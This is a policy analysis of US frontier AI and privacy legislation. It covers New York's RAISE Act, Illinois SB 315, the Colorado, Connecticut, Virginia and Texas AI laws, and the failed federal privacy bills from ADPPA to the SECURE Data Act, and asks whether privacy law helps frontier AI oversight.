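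The RAISE Act places its oversight office, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS). DIGIT receives the incident reports and can write rules. DFS has enforced a data-security rule since 2017, so New York is the most promising case of a data-security institution helping frontier AI oversight in a state without a general privacy law.

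Some lawyers make that connection. Davis Wright Tremaine points to the department's nearly ten years of regulating cybersecurity, and Jones Walker contrasts its enforcement record with that of California's emergency services office. State officials explained the choice more broadly, saying it built on the department's experience with complex, high-risk industries, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI?* (2025).

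The department's acting head, Kaitlin Asrow, described DIGIT to legislators in February 2026 as "a stand-alone office supported by DFS". Her testimony, Asrow (2026), *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, covers the cybersecurity rule at some length, but she justifies DIGIT separately, as a way to protect people online. The department's cybersecurity record may well have made it look like a safe choice, but neither official explanation relies on that record.

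The bill already had a 72-hour deadline when it still directed reports to the homeland security division, so the deadline may not have come from DFS, whose cybersecurity rule has the same one. The bill's drafters could still have copied the DFS rule, or the GDPR, which gives companies 72 hours to report a data breach to a regulator. The figure was already familiar from data-security law, and using it probably avoided an argument over the deadline. The drafters did not borrow the trigger for reporting, which in data-security law is usually the intrusion itself rather than a death or an injury.

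DFS's clearest influence on the RAISE Act comes from financial regulation and has little to do with data. The act has DFS charge large frontier developers for the cost of supervising them, as it already charges banks and insurers. The disclosure statement, which lists anyone who owns 5% or more of a private company, also resembles what financial regulators require of licence applicants. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) also draws on financial regulation, proposing that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

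DFS did not have a team ready to oversee frontier AI. Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire on 21 September 2026, little more than three months before the law takes effect. He is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The department has built expertise in a new technology before. Asrow testified that she tripled the staff of its virtual currency team and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. That is encouraging, but a cryptocurrency exchange is still a financial company, and a model that can plan a cyberattack is less familiar to the department.

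DIGIT has since opened registration, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Data law is more firmly connected to the attorney general's office, which enforces the SHIELD Act and can sue for the RAISE Act's main penalties. In November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead RAISE Act enforcement, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit also handles consumer privacy, cybersecurity and digital scams. An investigator who has questioned a retailer about exposed customer records will know roughly how to question a developer about the security of its weights, but will be less prepared to judge the quality of its tests for biological risk. James created the unit 17 months after legislators first passed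 the bill, so it can help enforce the law but played no part in passing it.

### Illinois SB 315

Illinois legislators passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in May 2026 by votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to the technology site AnIntent, which cites NBC News. Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups warned about liability, a lack of standards and the effect on open-source developers.

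Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July. Its drafters worked from the California and New York laws, and legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois.

| | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 training operations | The same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
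| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | DIGIT, within DFS | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | None required | Every year, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | None in the Act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same |
| Private right of action | None | None |
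| Takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later |

The main addition is a yearly audit, for which a large developer must hire an independent third party to check that it complies with the Act. This duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty to have a safety framework also starts in 2028, according to Wilson Sonsini. That is two years after California's began to apply, so Illinois accepted a later date for its stronger duty.

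Illinois also did not settle who is qualified to do the auditing, the problem that Espinel had raised in 2023. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that SB 315 creates no system for licensing auditors, although a draft federal bill would. Legislators passed the audit requirement anyway and left 18 months for the profession to develop. If it doesn't, developers may choose auditors who ask easy questions.

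SB 315 draws little from Illinois's own data laws. Illinois privacy law is best known for letting ordinary people sue, but only the attorney general can enforce SB 315, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Omitting a right to sue may have made the bill easier to pass. Companies that resented past biometric lawsuits would have fought such a right, and few people could show that a badly written safety framework had harmed them personally.

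Illinois has the strictest duty on developers of the three states but no general privacy law, while California, which has a long privacy record, dropped the same duty. Three states are too few to show that privacy law made no difference to how strict the AI laws are. Illinois also acted last, after the other two states had shown that such a law could pass, and with two leading developers in favour.

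### Whether a privacy law is necessary

New York and Illinois enacted frontier AI oversight without first passing a comprehensive privacy law, so such a law is not a prerequisite. Both states' AI laws require developers to address severe risks and penalize those who do not comply, and they are not obviously weaker than California's.

New York and Illinois can't refute the narrower claim that overseeing frontier AI requires some data law, if not a general privacy law, because both already had security and breach-notice laws. No other American state could refute it either, since all 50 have a breach-notice law. But little supports the claim. The attorney general's work on those laws is now of some use in New York, but the frontier statutes don't rely on their definitions or powers. A legislature could have given the same duties to an emergency agency that had never handled a data breach, much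 as Illinois did with its incident reports.

Another reply is that New York and Illinois copied California's SB 53, so if SB 53 needed the CCPA, they might have benefited from a privacy law they never passed. This is somewhat persuasive for Illinois, which had two finished statutes to work from. For New York, it explains the final wording better than the decision to legislate, because both houses had passed a stricter bill three months before Newsom signed SB 53.

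It is much less certain that Hochul would have signed that bill without California's example. She had doubts similar to those that led Newsom to veto SB 1047, and SB 53 gave her a compromise that another large state had already accepted. Without it, she might have negotiated a different text or vetoed the bill. California's example helped New York, but that doesn't necessarily mean privacy law did, because SB 53 took almost nothing from the CCPA.

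New York and Illinois cannot yet show whether oversight works as well without a general privacy law, because neither state's AI statute is in force. New York will begin oversight in January 2027 with a new office and a new enforcement unit, and Illinois will have no audits to examine until 2028. California started a year before New York and its attorney general has six years of experience enforcing privacy law, but the state still struggled to decide whether OpenAI had to report a hack. If New York does worse than California, its inexperience with privacy cases could be one reason, but so could its small staff and the definition of an incident that it took from California.

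## Colorado, Connecticut, Virginia and Texas: what followed their privacy laws

New York and Illinois regulated frontier AI without a comprehensive privacy law. Colorado, Connecticut, Virginia and Texas passed comprehensive privacy laws between 2021 and 2023. Their later AI bills mostly covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Only Connecticut added provisions aimed at frontier developers.

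| | Privacy law | Main AI bill | Position in December 2026 | Duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 2021 | SB 24-205 (2024), replaced by SB 26-189 (2026) | Replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None |
| Connecticut | 2022 | SB 5 (2026), after failures in 2024 and 2025 | Partly in force | Whistleblower protection |
| Virginia | 2021 | HB 2094 (2025) | Vetoed | None |
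| Texas | 2023 | HB 149 (2025) | In force since 1 January 2026 | None |

### From refusing a profile to contesting a decision

The early state privacy laws let people opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and profiling. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates or predicts something about a person, such as their finances, health or reliability. People can opt out of it only when the profile is used in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Colorado's law lists these decisions, including those on lending, housing, insurance, education, employment and health care.

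Suppose a woman in Denver applies to rent a flat from a large property company. The company's own software wrongly matches her with a former tenant of the same name who left owing rent. It gives her a low score, and a letting agent turns her down.

Under the privacy law, she could have told the company not to profile her, but only if she had known about the software before she applied. Even then, the company could have refused if the agent had properly considered the score alongside other information. She can ask to see her data and have the mistake corrected. The privacy law doesn't require the company to explain the rejection or reconsider her application, and it probably wouldn't cover a landlord with data on only a few thousand people.

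The next law a legislator would write follows more or less directly from her case. She needs to know that software is involved, to learn why she was refused, and to have a person reconsider. The landlord needs information from whoever made the software. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required all of this. It also required companies to tell people about their existing right under the privacy law to refuse profiling.

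The replacement keeps a lighter version of this structure. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the landlord must give notice that it uses the software, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must explain in plain language what part the software played in the decision. She can then ask for the types and sources of data the software used and correct the false record of unpaid rent, though she has no right to have the score itself corrected. She can also request a review by someone with authority to overturn the decision, but the landlord must provide one only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

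The new statute builds on Colorado's privacy law. It uses that law's definition of "personal data". It also takes the core of the law's definition of "consumer" and adds employees and job applicants. The right to correct data also relies on the privacy law.

### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado's SB 24-205 required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful unequal results that nobody intended. Companies that used these systems also needed a risk management programme and regular impact assessments.

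Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024 with reservations, and it was due to take effect in February 2026. Support for the law then weakened, according to a complaint that xAI (2026), Elon Musk's AI company, later filed against the state. A month after the signing, Polis and others promised changes to "minimize unintended consequences". In May 2025 Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser, a US senator, two members of Congress and the mayor of Denver asked legislators to delay the law until January 2027. In August legislators delayed it only until 30 June 2026, in an act that GLACIS (2026) identifies as SB 25B-004.

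xAI sued on 9 April 2026. It argued that the discrimination provisions would force developers to rework their models' output to fit the state's preferred viewpoints, according to the National Law Review. The federal government moved to join the suit on 24 April, the first time it had intervened in a case against a state AI regulation, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Its objection was that companies had to prevent unintentional differences between groups, while the law exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

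Three days later, a court paused enforcement at the joint request of xAI and the state. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that xAI had to renew its request for an injunction within 28 days of final rules or a replacement law.

Legislators introduced the replacement bill, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May after votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The lawsuit doesn't fully explain this speed, because a state work group had already proposed a similar framework, as described in Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to wider worries about overregulation, reflected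 in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay parts of its AI Act.

The new law drops the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. It mostly keeps duties of notice, documentation, correction and human review. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. Legislators gave his department $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would need four-tenths of one employee. By comparison, California's justice department had asked for eight posts to enforce SB 53.

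No AI decision law is enforceable in Colorado today. The repeal of SB 24-205 takes effect when its replacement does, on 1 January 2027, so on a literal reading the 2024 law's duties have been in effect since 30 June 2026. But the court order stops Weiser from enforcing them, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that he had promised not to. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the old law "never implemented". The rejected tenant in Denver still has only her rights under the 2021 privacy law.

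That may not change immediately in January. The suit was still pending in October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), and LawFuel reports that the pause on enforcement also covers the new law. EPIC, the privacy group that Butler heads, thinks the repeal may make some or all of xAI's claims moot (*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*).

Weiser must also adopt rules by 1 January. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, his office published a first draft in August and a revised one in October. Crenshaw (2026) wrote *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. The office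 had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

### Connecticut, Virginia and Texas

Connecticut's main AI bill failed twice before it passed. In 2025 the Senate approved a version that would have made companies disclose their use of AI, but the House did not take it up after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. He feared the bill would hurt the state's technology sector, according to Hartford Business Journal's *What are the new AI laws in Connecticut?*, which notes that 2025 was the second year in a row without AI rules for business.

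In June 2025 Lamont signed amendments to Connecticut's privacy law that require businesses to disclose in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train large language models. Recording Law's *Connecticut AI Laws and Regulation* (2026) gives July 2026 as the starting date. The amendments also extended the right to refuse profiling, which had covered only fully automated decisions. Connecticut therefore gained some limits on automated decisions through its privacy law in a year when the AI bill failed.

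The AI bill returned in 2026 as SB 5 and passed the Senate 32 to 4 and the House 131 to 17, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*. Lamont signed it in late May. It had become a broad online safety package, which the Office of Governor Ned Lamont presented chiefly as protection for children in *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* lists 39 sections on subjects including companion chatbots, hiring tools, layoff notices and labels for AI-generated content. They take effect in stages between October 2026 and January 2028.

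It keeps little of Colorado's original approach. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the employment rules require disclosure but no risk assessment, and do not address algorithmic discrimination. They apply to systems that employers start using in or after October 2027.

In February 2025, Virginia's legislature narrowly passed HB 2094, a bill much closer to Colorado's. It would have required developers to disclose the risks and limits of high-risk systems, and companies using those systems to have a risk management plan or follow a recognised framework (IAPP, *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*). Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March (Levi and Ridgway, 2025, *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions*), calling it "a burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework" (Baker Botts, *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill*).

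In his veto message, Youngkin also argued that Virginia already had laws on discrimination, privacy and data use. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had similarly argued, in its letter asking for the veto, that legislators should rely on existing laws first and add new ones only if those proved inadequate. The privacy law thus became part of the argument against an AI law, the reverse of what people who call it a foundation expect. The same argument would be much weaker against a frontier bill, because Virginia's privacy law doesn't deal with risks such as biological weapons.

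Texas also began with a bill similar to Colorado's law. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, first proposed broad duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination in *Texas House Bill HB1709* (Texas Legislature, 2025). HB 149, the bill he later got passed, mainly bans conduct with a harmful purpose. Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* summarises the bans as covering AI that a company intentionally develops or deploys to discriminate, impair constitutional rights, or incite harmful or criminal acts. The law also lets companies test products under legal protection for up to 36 months and requires them to give the attorney general "high-level" information on request.

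The Texas statute, *H.B. No. 149*, is also directly connected to data law. Its first substantive change is to the state's law on fingerprints, face scans and other biometric identifiers.

### The legislators who wrote both kinds of law

Much of the resemblance between these bills comes from a small group of legislators. Robert Rodriguez sponsored Colorado's privacy law in 2021 and both of its AI laws. Monica Duran, who carried the privacy bill in the Colorado House, was a lead sponsor of SB 26-189. James Maroney wrote Connecticut's privacy law and led the state's AI bills, and Capriglione sponsored both laws in Texas. Virginia is a partial exception, because HB 2094's sponsor, Michelle Maldonado, joined the legislature after it passed the privacy law. In 2025, however, she introduced a bill that combined consumer data protection with transparency about AI training data, according to the Consumer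 Federation of America.

These legislators also worked together in the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, which the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank focused mainly on data privacy, started in 2023. More than 200 legislators from over 45 states soon took part, according to AI CERTs. The Forum's *FPF no longer coordinates the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* (2025) lists Maroney as chair of the steering committee, with Rodriguez, Maldonado and Capriglione among its members. Maureen Mahoney, the policy director of California's privacy agency, was also a member. The Forum withdrew in February 2025, after opponents of state AI laws had criticised its role, and Princeton University reportedly took over.

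The group also exchanged drafts. In an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, the legislators said they were working together on bills for 2025 and would release draft models by early January. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers* describes a session on a Texas bill, a Connecticut bill and a framework for other states to use.

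The wording of the AI bills shows this effect. Colorado's 2024 law and Capriglione's first Texas bill both define algorithmic discrimination as "any condition in which" an AI system produces certain unlawful results. A Future of Privacy Forum report for state lawmakers divides the drafting into questions: what counts as AI, in which settings the law applies, how much the system must affect a decision, whom the law binds and whom it exempts. These questions suit a hiring tool, but they don't lead to a computing threshold or a test for dangerous capabilities, because they rest on the assumption that harm comes through a decision about someone.

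### Whether any of this is frontier AI oversight

Colorado's two AI laws define their scope by the kind of decision a system affects, and neither is a frontier AI law. A general chatbot falls outside SB 26-189 if nobody markets or intends it for such decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. A frontier developer could meet every duty in the statute without testing whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent.

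Texas comes slightly closer to frontier AI oversight, since its ban on inciting crime could in principle apply to an attack with many victims. But the ban depends on the developer's intent, so it doesn't require precautions against releasing a dangerous model by mistake or losing control of one.

Connecticut is the exception. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) lists frontier models among the areas in which SB 5 sets requirements, and Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* calls this part "frontier model governance". The Future of Privacy Forum describes it more specifically as whistleblower protection. This places a binding duty on frontier developers and may expose dangers that a company would rather hide. It is only one element of frontier AI oversight, however, because protecting employees who report a bad safety test result does not by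 itself require the company to run the test.

### Help for a neighbouring law, or a diversion

The experience of these four states can be read as evidence that privacy law speeds up the AI law that most resembles it. When Texas passed HB 149 in June 2025, IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* counted it as the fourth state with a cross-sector AI law, after California, Colorado and Utah. All four states with AI laws already had comprehensive privacy laws, which fewer than half of all states had at the time. Sponsors could reuse the privacy laws' definitions and lists of important decisions, and their attorneys general already enforced similar duties. Colorado passed its AI law less than three years after its privacy law.

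Colorado's first AI law, SB 24-205, was signed early, but if SB 26-189 starts on time, Coloradans will have waited more than two and a half years since then for much weaker duties. Most states with privacy laws have passed nothing like SB 24-205. Privacy law probably makes such a bill easier to write, but it does much less to overcome opposition from companies and governors.

The other interpretation, which is somewhat plausible, is that privacy law draws effort towards decisions about consumers and away from severe risks. Few state legislators know technology well, and two who do, Rodriguez in Colorado and Maroney in Connecticut, spent three sessions writing, defending and rewriting bills on automated decisions. Their shared drafts started from privacy concepts. If they had spent those sessions on safety frameworks and incident reports, one of their states might have had a frontier law by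 2025.

But this case is circumstantial. The record set out here doesn't include a sponsor saying that he put severe risks aside to work on automated decisions, or a frontier bill that legislators dropped to make room for one on automated decisions. A 2025 Colorado bill to protect whistleblowers at companies that build foundation models failed, but that alone doesn't show that SB 24-205 was the reason.

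There are also good reasons to doubt that privacy law diverted these states from frontier AI. Colorado's legislators wrote SB 24-205 in the same months that California first took up SB 1047, when no state had a frontier law to copy. The largest AI companies are mostly in California, so legislators in Virginia and Texas had less reason to consider regulating them. Issues other than privacy also competed for attention. Colorado's other AI law of 2026 covers chatbots, with rules on children's safety and suicide, and Connecticut's governor also gave priority to young people.

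In New York, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, another member of the working group's steering committee, introduced a bill on commercial AI in 2025, while Bores and Gounardes took the RAISE Act through the same legislature. In California, Bauer-Kahan and Irwin, who had written the 2024 bills applying data law to AI, signed the group's open letter about bills for 2025, according to IAPP's copy of the letter. The state passed SB 53 in September 2025. Where a legislature has enough interested members, work on one kind of AI law does not seem to stop work on the other. Smaller legislatures may have less room. Connecticut eventually managed both by putting them in one bill, which Maroney, a privacy legislator, helped write.

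The reaction to these laws is more likely to set back frontier AI oversight. EPIC calls Colorado's 2024 law a prime target in the Trump administration's attempts to preempt state AI legislation, and Polis himself supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal was still singling out the law two months after Colorado had replaced it. A rule aimed narrowly at algorithmic discrimination would not affect California's SB 53, but a general moratorium on state AI laws would, even though SB 53 has nothing to do with the hiring and lending decisions that started the dispute.

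## Congress: why general privacy bills have failed since 2022

Congress has been divided over preemption of state privacy laws since long before preemption began to threaten state AI laws. Since 2022, members have proposed three general privacy bills, each of which tried to settle how far federal law should displace state law. None reached a floor vote in either chamber, and each made less progress than the one before.

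| | ADPPA (2022) | APRA (2024) | SECURE Data Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backers | Both parties | Both parties | Republicans only |
| Effect on state privacy laws | Displaces most, but preserves 16 categories of state law | Displaces most, with listed exceptions | Displaces any that relate to the bill |
| Private right of action | Yes, after two years | Yes | None |
| Rules on algorithms | Ban on discriminatory uses of data, design evaluations, impact assessments | Similar at first, but gone by June 2024 | Notice of fully automated decisions and a right to opt out |
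| Furthest step | Full committee approved it | Subcommittee approved it | Subcommittee held a hearing |

### The American Data Privacy and Protection Act

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the ADPPA by 53 votes to 2 on 20 July 2022 (*Roll Call Vote #137*, 2022). The two opponents, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, were California Democrats. Brett Guthrie and John Joyce, the Republicans behind the 2026 bill, voted for the ADPPA.

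The bill had such wide support because it was a trade that gave each party what it most wanted. Republicans got preemption of state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) explains that the bill would have displaced most state laws on the subjects it covered, including the general privacy laws of the five states that then had one. Democrats got a private right of action, though people would have had to wait two years to use it and notify a public enforcer before suing. The bill also spared some state laws that mattered to particular members, such as Illinois's biometric law and Californians' right to sue over data breaches, and it would have let California's privacy agency enforce the federal statute.

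Section 207 would have required the yearly impact assessments that Kerry described, which applied only to large data holders. It would also have required companies that develop algorithms to collect, process or transfer personal data to evaluate the design before deploying them, according to Mayer Brown (2022). A young laboratory too small for the yearly assessment might still have had to do this evaluation. No other provision in the three bills came closer in timing to frontier AI oversight, which also depends on checks before release. But the evaluation, like the yearly assessments, was about harms such as discrimination, not weapons.

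Jan Schakowsky, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the bill, hoped for a House vote the following week, while California members promised to seek more changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Landmark Tech Privacy Protection Bill Approved by House Panel*. California's attorney general and nine others complained that the bill set a "ceiling" on privacy rights instead of a "floor". On 1 September Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco and controlled the House schedule, said the bill did not guarantee the same protections as California's existing law.

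The bill also met resistance in the Senate, where Maria Cantwell, whose Commerce Committee would have handled it, saw "major enforcement holes" in it and Schumer reportedly refused to bring it to a vote. According to LegiScan's *US HB8152* (2022), the House committee filed its formal report on 30 December, four days before that Congress ended.

Pelosi never fully explained why she held the bill back, but the lopsided committee vote makes a shortage of support an unlikely reason. She more probably saw little point in asking dozens of California Democrats to vote against their own state's law for a bill that the Senate would not take up. In August, 48 public interest groups had warned her that failure might "forestall progress on this issue for years to come", and so far they have been right.

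### The American Privacy Rights Act

McMorris Rodgers, who became the House committee's chair in 2023, negotiated the next bill with Cantwell, the senator who had helped stop the previous one. They published a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) on 7 April 2024. It again combined preemption of state laws with a private right of action.

The draft's section on civil rights and algorithms would also have banned uses of data that discriminate by race, sex, religion or disability, among other traits. Large data holders that used algorithms to make a "consequential decision" about someone would have needed impact assessments from independent third parties, The Record reports. This went further than the ADPPA, which would have let companies assess themselves, and Espinel had opposed this kind of outside review at the October 2023 hearing.

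A House subcommittee approved the bill on 23 May. On 20 June a new draft appeared without the provisions on civil rights and algorithms, which had taken up 13 of the bill's 174 pages. McMorris Rodgers was apparently trying to win over Republican colleagues. CDT had called a privacy law "the first step" against AI harms eight months earlier, but CDT's Eric Null said the removal would make it "nearly impossible for civil society to support the bill".

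The bill did not win enough Republicans either. The full committee was due to debate and vote on it on 27 June, but McMorris Rodgers cancelled the session minutes before it was to begin. House Republican leaders had made their opposition to the bill known, reportedly in large part because of the right to sue. Pallone blamed them for interfering in the committee's work.

The dispute over algorithms made the bill's last week worse, but it probably did not decide the outcome, because Republican leaders still opposed the bill after the disputed provisions were removed. McMorris Rodgers, who wrote the bill with Cantwell, retired from Congress in January 2025, and Cantwell lost her committee chairmanship when Republicans took control of the Senate.

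### The SECURE Data Act

Guthrie, the next chair of the House committee, set up an all-Republican privacy working group led by Joyce in February 2025. Joyce told Roll Call that one of its aims was a bill that could "earn consensus among committee Republicans". He introduced the bill on 21 April 2026 as H.R. 8413. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero (2026), in *SECURE Data Act*, call it an "opening salvo" that will probably need considerable revision.

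The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026), covers companies that handle the data of more than 200,000 people a year and have at least $25 million in revenue, along with smaller firms that earn much of their money by selling data. Besides honouring people's rights to see, correct, delete and transfer their data, these companies would have to:

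- get consent before processing sensitive data
- collect only what they need for the purposes they have disclosed
- keep reasonable security practices
- register with the FTC if they are data brokers

The bill's limit on collection is the weaker kind of data minimisation. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the bill, but only after giving a company 45 days to fix the problem. Individuals could not sue under it, and they would lose their current right to sue under the Video Privacy Protection Act, which the bill repeals.

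The bill's rules on automated decisions are narrow. If they applied to the woman in Denver whose landlord's software confused her with another tenant, the landlord would have to warn her that software makes the decision and let her opt out, but only if no human took part in the decision. If a letting agent looked at the score before turning her down, she would probably lose both rights.

The rules also apply only to refusals of health care, rental housing or a job, so they leave out loans and insurance. The coverage of jobs may have little effect, because the bill's definition of a consumer excludes anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context".

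The bill still lets companies use personal data for "internal research to develop, improve, or repair a product, service, or technology", an exception that could matter more to AI developers than any of these duties. A developer would surely argue that training a model counts as such research. If courts agreed, the bill would do little to restrict training on personal data, the one area where a strict privacy law might have affected frontier models directly.

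Its single-sentence preemption clause would bar states from keeping or enforcing any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act". That wording is much vaguer than the ADPPA's, which would have displaced only laws that its provisions "covered" and listed many exceptions. Congress used "relates to" in its 1974 statute on workplace pension and benefit plans. The Supreme Court first read the phrase very broadly, then narrowed its reading in 1995 because almost anything can relate to almost anything else.

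Zweifel-Keegan and Botero expect the clause to displace state privacy laws, data-broker registries and possibly some sector-specific laws. Colorado's new law on automated decisions would be at serious risk because it covers the same decisions and borrows from the state's privacy law. So would AB 1008, which is part of the CCPA, and perhaps AB 2013, the law on training-data summaries. California's SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois look much safer because they don't regulate personal data. A developer might still argue that these laws' provisions on securing model weights "relate to" the bill's security section. That argument seems weak, but it could keep a state in court for a year or two.

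The subcommittee took no vote at its hearing on 3 June, but members divided by party. Gus Bilirakis, its Republican chair, said state laws confuse businesses and leave people in other states unprotected. Pallone called the bill's preemption of state laws "sweeping". He said Maryland could no longer ban the sale of sensitive data, and Californians could no longer have every data broker delete their information in one step. Fitzgerald, of EPIC, told members that the bill was weaker on data minimisation than earlier bipartisan bills.

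Republicans Kat Cammack and Cliff Bentz also had doubts. Cammack wanted companies to get people's agreement before sharing their data. Bentz wondered how much consent is worth, since he clicks "yes" on policies he has barely read.

By the end of August the bill had 11 sponsors, all Republicans, and LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) listed no action after its referral to committee in April. The bill will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and in early December there was almost no chance that both chambers would pass it by then.

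### Why the bargain keeps failing

A retailer that sells online in every state had five general state privacy laws to follow in 2022 and 24 by July 2026. A federal law would help the retailer only if it displaced the state laws. Otherwise, it would be a twenty-fifth law to follow. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* cites an estimate that fragmented privacy rules could cost the economy $1 trillion, including $200 billion for small businesses. The figure comes from an advocate and may well be too high, but it is easy to see why the retailer would want a single set of rules, and most Republicans in Congress want one too.

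One of the retailer's customers in California has the opposite interest. Preemption would take away rights she already has, so her representative wants federal law to set a minimum and leave stricter state laws alone. If he has to accept preemption, he will want something in return, usually a right to sue. With that right, her protection would not depend on whether the FTC's current leaders care about privacy.

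The retailer fears a federal right to sue more than any other concession. In most states today, only a public official can take it to court for breaking the general privacy law. A federal right would let customers everywhere bring class actions, and Facebook's $650 million settlement in Illinois gives some idea of the cost. The retailer might prefer 24 manageable state laws to one federal law that carries that risk.

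The ADPPA was a fragile compromise. The national standard became less uniform with each state law the bill left in place, and the bill's limits on lawsuits weakened the right to sue. Members could therefore agree with the general bargain and still reject its terms.

New state privacy laws make the bargain harder to strike. A representative from a state without one gives up nothing by voting to preempt state laws. Once her legislature passes one, she has constituents' rights to defend, and probably a governor and an attorney general who will object if she votes to override them.

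The state laws have also hardened Republican opposition to private lawsuits, because most leave enforcement to public officials. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero report that the SECURE Data Act's drafters justify leaving out private lawsuits by pointing to this consensus among the states. In 2022 Joyce voted for a bill with a right to sue, but four years later he sponsored one without it.

In theory, a growing patchwork of state laws should also make a federal bill easier to pass, because companies would be more willing to make concessions to get uniform rules. There is little sign of that yet. One reason may be that many of the newer state laws are similar enough that a company can meet most of them with a single compliance programme.

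### What AI did to the bargaining

In 2022, rules on algorithms probably helped the ADPPA by giving Democrats and civil-rights groups protections that most states did not offer, which made preemption easier to accept. By 2024, similar rules had become a third point of dispute, alongside preemption and lawsuits. McMorris Rodgers lost support on the right when she kept them and on the left when she dropped them.

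By 2026, AI came up in the debate mostly as a reason for preemption. In its statement, the Chamber cites California's new rules on automated decisions as a recent example of the growing patchwork of state laws. Such rules make a federal privacy law that displaces them more attractive to business and less acceptable to the people who fought for them. AI has therefore made the old dispute over preemption more important to both sides, but neither has become more flexible.

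Even if Congress had compromised on algorithms, it would still have had nearly all the work of frontier AI oversight to do, because the AI provisions in all three bills dealt with discrimination and decisions about individuals.

### Data security and the national-security exception

Congress has tried and failed since 2005 to pass a general breach-notice law, even though data security looks like an easier subject than privacy. The House approved a bill in December 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. President Obama proposed a 30-day deadline for notifying customers in January 2015. That April, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a bill 29 to 20 over Democratic objections, but it went no further. Even the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which exposed the records of about 147 million people, did not lead to a federal law.

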